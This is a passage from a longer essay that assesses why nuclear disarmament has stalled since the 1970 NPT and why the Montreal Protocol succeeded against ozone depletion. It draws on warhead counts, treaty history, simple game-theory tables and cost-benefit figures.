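The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in 1968 that committed them to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament, and China and France joined it in 1992. The world now has less than a fifth of the warheads it had in 1986. But the cuts have slowed, the number of warheads available for use is rising, and no nuclear-armed countries are negotiating limits on their arsenals. Hardly anyone defends climate change or drug-resistant bacteria as useful, but many people who understand the danger of nuclear weapons oppose disarmament because they think the weapons prevent war.

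Disarmament means reducing nuclear weapons towards zero. It is more ambitious than arms control, which limits the weapons, or non-proliferation, which keeps them from spreading to more countries.

### What the nuclear states promised

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 agreed, in Article VI, to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

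In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held unanimously that Article VI requires countries to conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament, not just to hold them. The opinion was only advisory. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, sued the nuclear states for failing to negotiate. The court dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether the claim was right.

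The treaty's parties review it about every five years and take decisions by consensus. In 2000 the nuclear states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the conference agreed on 13 practical steps. Governments did not carry out several of the most important ones:

- They were to bring the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force. It still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, Russia and China, as Kimball (2026) notes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*.
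- They were to conclude a treaty against producing material for bombs within five years. They have not begun to negotiate it.
- They were to preserve the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

The 2010 conference adopted a plan with 64 actions, and no conference since has agreed on a substantive outcome.

Countries that had tired of waiting for nuclear-armed states to disarm wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 of them voted to adopt in 2017. It bans making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The treaty has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined, so for now it binds only countries without nuclear weapons. Its parties hope to stigmatize nuclear weapons as earlier treaties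 stigmatized chemical weapons and landmines.

### How many warheads remain

The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the NPT came into force. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building, and the total peaked at roughly 70,000 in 1986. It had fallen to about 22,600 by 2010. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the latest estimate, 12,187 in January 2026. The total therefore fell by about 2,000 warheads a year between 1986 and 2010, and has fallen by about 650 a year since.

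The total includes retired warheads that Russia and the United States have yet to dismantle. SIPRI counts these separately from the usable stockpile. The distinction matters when comparing SIPRI's last two yearly estimates.

| | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable stockpile | 9,614 | 9,745 | +131 |
| Retired warheads | 2,627 | 2,442 | –185 |
| Total inventory | 12,241 | 12,187 | –54 |

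The total fell only because workers dismantled old warheads faster than armed forces acquired new ones. Not all of the 131 are new, since SIPRI revised its estimate for Russia. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the total will start rising too in the coming years, as dismantling slows and deployment speeds up. About 4,000 warheads are already on missiles or at bomber bases, and more than 2,000 of those are on high alert.

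China's arsenal is growing fastest. It had between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), and now has about 620. WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* reported that the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China would have to add nearly 100 a year to reach that number, but SIPRI estimates that it added only about 20 in 2025. Even 1,000 would be about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile.

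The smaller nuclear powers are moving in the same direction. President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026, and Britain has raised the limit on its arsenal from 225 warheads to 260. Both governments have stopped publishing how many warheads they have. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more.

### The end of New START

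The United States and Russia own 86% of the world's warheads, so treaties between them have accounted for most arms control. The last was New START, signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those for long-range missiles and bombers, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

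Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The United States and Russia had already used the one five-year extension the treaty allowed, and it expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries worked on a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that President Trump turned him down and that Trump's secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. The association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, blames Trump for wasting the opportunity.

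The two largest nuclear arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. That hasn't yet led to a surge in warheads, but either country could quickly deploy more by loading extra warheads onto missiles it already has. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell if this happens, because the treaty's declarations were their main official source on how many strategic warheads each side had deployed.

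### A third failed conference

The NPT's parties met again in New York in spring 2026 and finished on 22 May without an agreement, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The immediate cause was a paragraph that the United States insisted on including in the final document, stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the document to a decision.

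Agreement on Iran might not have saved the document, because governments were also divided over North Korea and Ukraine. The document would have done little for disarmament even if they had adopted it. The five nuclear states disagreed about most other things but had worked together to remove specific commitments from the text. The final draft no longer described disarmament as urgent or called for a successor to New START. It called only for "constructive dialogue" that could help progress towards disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) judged the draft significantly weaker than what the same governments had accepted before.

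International tension does not fully explain the failure either. Chatham House notes that in 1985 arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently bombed an Iraqi reactor, yet the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach a consensus.

### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated the 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They set no limits or timetable. In 2022 the three countries, with Britain and France, had also declared a world without nuclear weapons to be their ultimate goal, but the Shenzhen declaration left this out.

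Russia's deputy foreign minister said the next day that he saw no grounds to expect negotiations soon. China has traditionally refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi did not repeat that condition, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission is a small sign of movement, but weak evidence of a new policy.

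The three could still take modest steps. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that they warn one another before missile launches, as Russia already does with each of the others. These warnings would make it less likely that someone mistakes a test for an attack, but they would not reduce the number of warheads.

### Why neither side disarms first

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep their nuclear weapons or give them up. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B. Higher numbers are better.

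In the first table, each country would like best to be the only one with nuclear weapons.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B disarms | B keeps its weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A keeps its weapons | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B disarms, A gets 4 by keeping its weapons and 3 by disarming too. If B keeps its weapons, A gets 2 by keeping its own and 1 by disarming. A is therefore better off keeping its weapons whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, although both would get 3 by disarming together. The ten households faced the same problem with their levee.

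In the second table, each country would rather live in a world without nuclear weapons than be the only one to have them.

| Assurance game | B disarms | B keeps its weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A keeps its weapons | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best to disarm if B disarms, and to keep its weapons if B keeps them. Both could disarm, and neither would then have a reason to rearm. But both could also stay armed for ever, each waiting to be sure of the other. With these numbers, A should disarm if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If disarming alone would be a catastrophe, worth –7 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 90% sure. Disarmament is therefore harder when disarming alone is more dangerous, much as Barrett found that countries cooperate least when they have most to gain.

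Verification means checking that the other side has done what it promised. In the assurance game, verification is nearly all the countries need, because A will want to disarm if inspectors can convince it that B is disarming.

In the prisoner's dilemma, learning from an inspector that B has disarmed gives A no reason to do the same. Verification can still help if each side can respond when it catches the other cheating. Suppose A promises to disarm but secretly keeps its weapons, and B has an 80% chance of finding out in time to rearm. A gets 2 if B finds out and 4 if not, for an average of 2.4, which is worse than the 3 it would get by keeping its promise. If B had only a 30% chance of finding out in time, A would average 3.4 and would do better to cheat.

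Inspection also becomes harder as the numbers fall. Russia would gain almost nothing by hiding 20 warheads while the United States had 4,000, but if the United States had none, those 20 could destroy its largest cities. Governments can count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but a warhead fits in a small room, and New START did not limit warheads in storage. This is one reason cutting from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 was easier than cutting from 12,000 to zero will be.

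Governments already disagree about what inspectors can detect. American officials claim that China secretly tested a nuclear device in June 2020, with a force of 10 tons of TNT, about a 1,500th of the Hiroshima bomb. An explosion that small is hard to tell from a minor earthquake or a mining blast. In October 2026, one US official cited this difficulty to argue that nobody can verify the test ban treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The same report describes American and French interest in talks on better monitoring, which would be a more constructive response.

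Verification does not help when a country wants nuclear weapons for a purpose other than matching its rival's. Pakistan relies on its nuclear weapons partly to offset India's larger army. It may prefer both countries keeping their nuclear weapons to both giving them up, in which case even perfect inspection would not change its choice.

Two-player tables also leave out the problem of a third country. Suppose that Russia wants as many warheads as the United States, while the United States wants as many as Russia and China combined. If China has 600, no set of numbers satisfies both countries, because each time Russia catches up, the United States wants 600 more. Some Americans already cite China's growing arsenal as a reason to deploy more weapons. China answers that the other two should cut first because they have several times as many. After the summit, Trump told Reuters that it is hard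 for a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half (*Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, The Straits Times).

It is hard to know which table describes the real rivals, because every government has a reason to say it would disarm if the others did. The best evidence for the assurance game comes from the end of the Cold War. At Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over American plans for missile defence. In autumn 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts within days. Neither side had inspectors checking the other, so trust mattered more than verification then. The two countries have had little trust in each other since Russia invaded Ukraine.

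Conflict within countries matters too, as it does for the climate. America's new land-based missile, the Sentinel, will cost about 81% more than planned. Kristensen and Korda write that before officials approved the Sentinel, they dismissed alternatives that looked workable and potentially far cheaper. Senators from states with missile bases have defended the land-based force for decades because it brings their states jobs. Those states would lose a great deal if the force were cut, while each taxpayer would save only a small amount.

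### The case for deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Defenders of nuclear deterrence understand the stakes as well as anyone, and many spent their careers calculating what the weapons would do. They conclude that the weapons are terrible enough to prevent the wars in which someone might use them.

Two world wars within 31 years killed about 80 million people. The great powers have not fought each other on that scale since 1945, although the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies for four decades. Leaders in 1914 could imagine winning a short war, but no Soviet or American leader could expect to gain from a war that would destroy Moscow and Washington on the first day. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought this deterrent so reliable that he argued in 1981 that more countries should perhaps have nuclear weapons.

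A world without nuclear weapons could also be more dangerous than it sounds. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 2009 that countries would still know how to build them. Many would keep plans to do so quickly, and in a crisis each would fear that its rival had already started. The first to finish might use its weapons before the other caught up. The dozens of countries that rely on American nuclear protection would need some other defence, and a few, such as South Korea, might build their own bombs.

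Defenders of nuclear weapons often cite Ukraine. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for promises to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so they might not have protected it. But other governments have still concluded that nuclear weapons protect against invasion, and SIPRI's director said in 2026 that some world leaders now recommend them as a guarantee against attack.

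If these arguments are right, stalled disarmament is not a failure to respond to a known danger, because governments responded by making deterrence safer. They put missiles on submarines that an enemy can't find, so no government has to fire first for fear of losing all its missiles, and they set up hotlines between capitals. Article VI is a difficulty for this view, because the same governments signed it. In their 2022 statement, they dealt with this by calling for a world without nuclear weapons "with undiminished security for all", a condition that a believer in deterrence can always say has not been met.

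The argument also justifies fewer weapons than the largest powers have. China deterred attack for decades with a couple of hundred warheads. Supporters of a large American arsenal reply that the United States has allies to protect, and that it needs to be able to destroy an enemy's missiles as well as its cities.

### Accidents and humanitarian harm

Deterrence works only if nobody fires by mistake, and there have been some narrow escapes. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer,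 Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

A defender of deterrence can say that the safeguards worked each time, but in two of these cases the safeguard was one man's judgement, and someone else might have been on duty. The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan can also be argued both ways. India struck air and missile bases that probably had a nuclear role, which deterrence was supposed to prevent. Both sides then took care not to escalate, as deterrence was supposed to ensure.

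Small risks also add up. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year amounts to a 63% chance over a century, and a 0.1% chance each year amounts to about 10%. At the ban treaty's first review conference, which opened on 30 November 2026, the South African diplomat Xolisa Mabhongo said that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons for ever without anyone using them "defies credibility".

The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence of how large the risk is. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, since the first Soviet test in 1949. The world's chance of getting through that period without a nuclear war would have been 93% if the yearly risk had been 0.1%, and still 46% if it had been 1%.

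This uncertainty leaves the argument about deterrence open. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 1% chance each year of a world war that kills 50 million people, an average of 500,000 deaths a year. Suppose that with them, the only such war would be a nuclear one that kills two billion. The weapons then save lives on average only if the yearly chance of that war is below one in 4,000. Nobody can measure a risk that small from 77 years of history, so well-informed people can reasonably disagree.

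The humanitarian argument doesn't depend on that estimate. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945, and the Red Cross has concluded that no country or agency could care adequately for the victims of another attack. Smoke from burning cities could also block sunlight and ruin harvests. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, though researchers disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough. Most of the deaths would occur in countries that took no part in the war and had no say over the weapons. Supporters of the ban treaty add that it is wrong to threaten the mass killing of civilians even if the threat deters an attack.

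These are good reasons for giving other countries a voice and for taking even a small chance of nuclear war very seriously. But they don't rebut the claim that disarmament would make war more likely. Someone who believes it can share all these humanitarian concerns and still want to keep the weapons.

### What the protests of the 1980s achieved

In the early 1980s millions of people acted on what they knew about the danger of nuclear weapons. About a million marched in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten American states that held a referendum on it that year. In October 1983 some two to three million people protested in western Europe against new American missiles.

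Large cuts followed. A 1987 treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in total. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. By 2010 the two countries had removed more than two thirds of the warheads that existed at the peak.

Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to disarmament. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a long history of the movement, gives it much of the credit. Reagan took office sceptical of arms control, but in an April 1982 radio address he said that nobody could win a nuclear war and told the protesters that he was with them. In 1981 his government had proposed eliminating medium-range missiles while under pressure from European public opinion. Gorbachev also listened to Western scientists and campaigners, and he temporarily stopped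 Soviet nuclear tests, as they had urged.

Others credit Reagan's military build-up. NATO began deploying the new missiles in 1983 despite the protests, and in this account the Soviet Union agreed to remove its own only because NATO then had missiles to remove in exchange. A third explanation is that Gorbachev needed to cut military spending and had stopped believing that the West would attack.

The timing suggests that the protests were not the main cause of the largest cuts. The marches peaked in 1982 and 1983, when arsenals were still growing, and most of the cuts in warheads came after 1989, as the Cold War ended and the movement shrank. By then, armies also had thousands of short-range weapons meant for a war in Germany that nobody expected any more. The protests probably helped bring Reagan to the negotiating table and made it easier for Gorbachev to trust him. If so, public pressure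 contributed to the success, but the success also required a change of leadership in Moscow that protesters could not have planned.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and others abandoned programmes that might have led to a bomb.

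Kennedy's statement was a warning in Schubert's sense rather than a prediction. Governments did act, and the NPT gave countries a way to renounce the bomb together with their neighbours, with international inspectors checking civilian nuclear plants. The treaty was only part of the reason countries held back. The United States protected many of them, and it threatened to withdraw support from South Korea and Taiwan if they pursued the bomb. Building a bomb is also expensive and can prompt a neighbour to build one too.

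Non-proliferation was easier than disarmament because the two strongest countries, the United States and the Soviet Union, each gained directly when fewer others had the bomb. Both were therefore willing to enforce it. Disarmament would require the same countries to give up weapons of their own. The two goals are connected, though, because countries without nuclear weapons accepted the NPT partly in return for Article VI. After the conference failed in May 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear states not to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

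### The four questions

The basic danger was public knowledge from August 1945, and the first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons. The possibility of worldwide famine became widely known only in 1983, but governments already understood the stakes. The fairest date from which to measure the failure to disarm is 1970, when Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force.

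Large cuts to nuclear arsenals were clearly a workable remedy. The United States and Russia have dismantled tens of thousands of warheads, and a smaller arsenal is cheaper to maintain. Complete elimination is harder because nobody has yet shown how inspectors could find the last hidden warheads or how countries could stop each other from rebuilding. Defenders of deterrence would also reject elimination as a remedy because they expect it to lead to war.

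Fifty-six years have been enough time to disarm. The steepest cuts took about a decade once leaders had decided on them, so the slow pace since 2010 is due to governments' choices rather than technical limits.

The five nuclear states have not achieved the disarmament they promised to negotiate, and they are not negotiating now. There are about two thirds fewer warheads than in 1970. The fall since 1986 is larger, but part of it came from removing warheads the superpowers had built after making the promise. The record looks better when compared with what might have happened, since fewer countries have the bomb than Kennedy feared, and treaties and alliances deserve some of the credit. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the two sides still disagree about whether this is due to deterrence, restraint or luck. Nuclear disarmament is therefore no counterexample to the mobilization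 claim for those who think the weapons keep the peace, but it is probably the most serious one for those who think the world has been lucky.

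## The ozone layer, where known stakes did bring action

Governments have handled ozone depletion far better than climate change, drug resistance or nuclear weapons. In 1974 two chemists warned that common industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main ones, and they have since ended nearly all use of them. The layer is now recovering. But the United States stood to gain from acting even if nobody else did, and companies found substitutes more cheaply than expected, so people disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves.

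### From a warning to a treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A layer of it, mostly 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Manufacturers first used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, because the alternatives were poisonous or flammable. They later used CFCs in spray cans, air conditioners and foam.

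Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, because almost nothing in the lower air breaks them down, and that sunlight there splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then passes it to a loose oxygen atom, leaving two molecules of ordinary oxygen and a chlorine atom that can repeat the process. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. Some CFCs last for a century or more, so the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

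Researchers had estimated in 1971 that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). American consumers soon cut their demand for spray cans by more than half, although an executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told the Senate that the theory that CFCs damaged the ozone layer was "purely speculative". In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Norway and Sweden brought in similar bans. Consumers gave up little because spray cans could use other propellants.

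Most European governments refused to follow. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to the producer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). American interest also faded after Ronald Reagan became president. In 1983 the United States still proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, which would have cost Americans almost nothing because they already had a national ban.

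In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. This was the ozone hole, and no model had predicted it. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Industrialized countries agreed to cut their CFC use to half its 1986 level by 1998, and to freeze their use of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The United States had wanted a 95% cut in CFCs, while the European Community had wanted only a freeze.

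### Acting before the cause was certain

When governments adopted the protocol, scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected changes in winds or solar activity. Research aircraft were flying into the hole from southern Chile that month. The first results from these flights, released about two weeks after the signing, showed that ozone was lowest where a chlorine compound was most abundant. In March 1988 a panel set up by NASA concluded that CFCs were the main cause, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Sunstein lists the panel's findings among those that helped bring about the treaty, but the panel reported them six months after the treaty was signed.

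Governments acted on a forecast. They had Molina and Rowland's chemistry and a 1986 scientific assessment that projected large ozone losses if CFC use kept growing. The Antarctic ozone hole alarmed the public, but the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that delegates left it out of their deliberations because nobody could yet explain it. Governments also knew that waiting for proof was risky, because gases released in the meantime would stay in the air for decades.

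Certainty still affected how far governments went. They agreed to cut CFC use by half while the cause of the ozone loss was in doubt, and to end it altogether in 1990, after the cause was settled. Before 1985, European governments had cited the same kind of doubt as a reason to do nothing, so uncertainty delayed action for years but did not prevent it.

### How the treaty works

The protocol limited trade to stop countries from staying out and selling CFCs to everyone else. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and banned imports of refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from those countries.

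Suppose a country earns $100 million a year from the refrigerators it sells abroad, and giving up CFCs would cost it $30 million a year. If treaty members buy 20% of those refrigerators, staying out costs the country $20 million a year in lost sales, so it stays out. Once members buy more than 30%, joining costs less than staying out. As in Nordhaus's proposed climate club, each new member makes staying out more expensive for the countries that haven't joined.

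Poorer countries had a fair objection to joining the protocol. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of its CFCs. The protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years and increase their use up to a low ceiling in the meantime, but India and China still stayed out. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals in poorer ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

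Governments can also tighten the treaty without negotiating a new one. Expert panels report to them at least every four years, and members can then vote for stricter limits on gases the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every member, without further ratification, if two-thirds vote for them, including majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use in industrialized countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The tighter limits mattered because the original 50% cut would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine.

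Adding a new group of gases to the protocol requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. The most recent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Companies had adopted HFCs as substitutes because they don't deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment commits countries to cut HFC use by about 80% by 2047. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported in November 2026 that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it.

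Money for this work is now running short. In November 2026 governments gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier budgets. The fund had received $965 million for the previous three years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the fund would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

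### What happened to the ozone layer

The latest full UN assessment, from 2022, found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty bans (Braun, 2023, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*). If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to a notice from NOAA, the US agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere (*Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

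The size of the ozone hole still varies with the weather. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, and in 2026 it was the largest in a decade, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the polar air cold and isolated. The 2026 hole would have been between a tenth and a fifth larger if chlorine and bromine levels had been as high as in 2000, when ozone-depleting gases peaked, according to figures from a NASA scientist in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

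The treaty has also slowed global warming, because CFCs trap heat. Its original measures will avoid up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), and the Kigali Amendment should avoid another 0.3–0.5°C by 2100.

At least one group of producers cheated on the treaty. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The treaty's members took up the matter, Chinese authorities inspected factories and seized illegal stocks, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. The treaty worked here because scientists could measure the gas in the air instead of relying on what governments reported. But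 some of the illegal CFC-11 is still in the foam and will leak out slowly. Montzka explained in South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track* that nobody knows how much there is, and that a large amount could delay the recovery by a few more years.

A legal source of emissions may do more harm. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting gases that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Both assumptions were wrong, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). About 3.6% escapes, and the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions are therefore about nineteen times what they would be if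 use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% escaped. At current rates, this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. Governments discussed the problem in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

### Would the United States have acted alone?

Sunstein attributes the Montreal Protocol's success mainly to American self-interest. He compared what US officials and economists expected the country to gain and lose under that treaty and under the Kyoto Protocol, which the US never ratified. The figures are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

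| | US benefits | US costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal, United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, all members comply | 12 | 325 | –313 |
| Kyoto, United States acts alone | 0 | 325 | –325 |

On these figures, the United States would get $65 in benefits for each dollar it spent on the Montreal cuts, even if no other country made cuts. It would get less than 4 cents for each dollar it spent on Kyoto, even if every member complied. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was never a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States had no reason to hold back, whatever other countries did.

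The two halves of the table are not fully comparable. The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used a low discount rate and counted deaths as far ahead as 2165. The Kyoto figures come from Nordhaus and his colleague Joseph Boyer, whose method gives distant harm less weight. The EPA expected more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer by 2165 without controls. A rougher estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, is that the Montreal treaty would prevent 333,500 such deaths worldwide by 2060. Either most of the American benefit comes after 2060, or one of the estimates is badly off. But even if the EPA overstated the benefit of the United States acting alone by a factor of sixty, that benefit would still have covered the cost.

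Sunstein claims only that politicians had a rough sense of this balance, not that senators studied these tables. The timing supports him. The Reagan administration was divided over CFCs until its Council of Economic Advisers calculated that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler also found that many countries had cut CFCs earlier and by more than the treaty required.

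### What the treaty and the substitutes added

Others give more credit to the treaty's design and to the search for substitutes, which lowered the cost of giving up CFCs. The American record before 1987 supports them. The United States had banned CFCs in spray cans, the easiest use to give up, but still used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and factories. The protocol's 50% cut was measured from 1986, eight years after that ban, so the ban could not count towards it, even though Sunstein writes that the country had essentially complied with the protocol before it existed. The slowness to cut other uses suggests that the benefits of acting alone were not so clear to Americans.

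The companies' behaviour also suggests that regulation lowered costs. DuPont largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when new limits seemed unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when they seemed likely. It then supported an international agreement and warned that without broad membership, production would move to countries that had not joined. ICI opposed controls until it saw a market for replacements. Once the limits were in place, electronics companies that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs switched to water, or to soldering methods that needed no cleaning. The final cost was lower than the EPA's $21 billion estimate.

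That estimate also supports Sunstein's argument, since the EPA made it before the treaty had affected costs, and $21 billion was already small compared with the benefits. The prospect of cheap substitutes therefore came before the treaty, although fear of regulation had helped create that prospect. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty in order to sell them. A similar commercial interest may have helped in 2022, when the US Senate ratified the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, since American companies already made replacements for HFCs.

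Official projections from the time show how much depended on other countries. They give the expected loss of ozone.

| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

If the United States had acted alone, it would have delayed ozone loss by a few decades, but growing CFC use elsewhere would then have destroyed almost as much ozone as if it had done nothing. Self-interest explains why the United States led, but saving the ozone layer required a treaty that poorer countries had reason to join.

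A better-designed climate treaty might not work as well as the Montreal Protocol. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, objected that climate change comes from a much broader set of activities than ozone depletion does and takes many more kinds of measures to address. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and for most of them the gases were a minor product. Still, the cost of a climate treaty depends partly on its rules. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would have cost the United States $852 billion without trading in emission permits and $91 billion with worldwide trading.

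### What the case does for the mobilization claim

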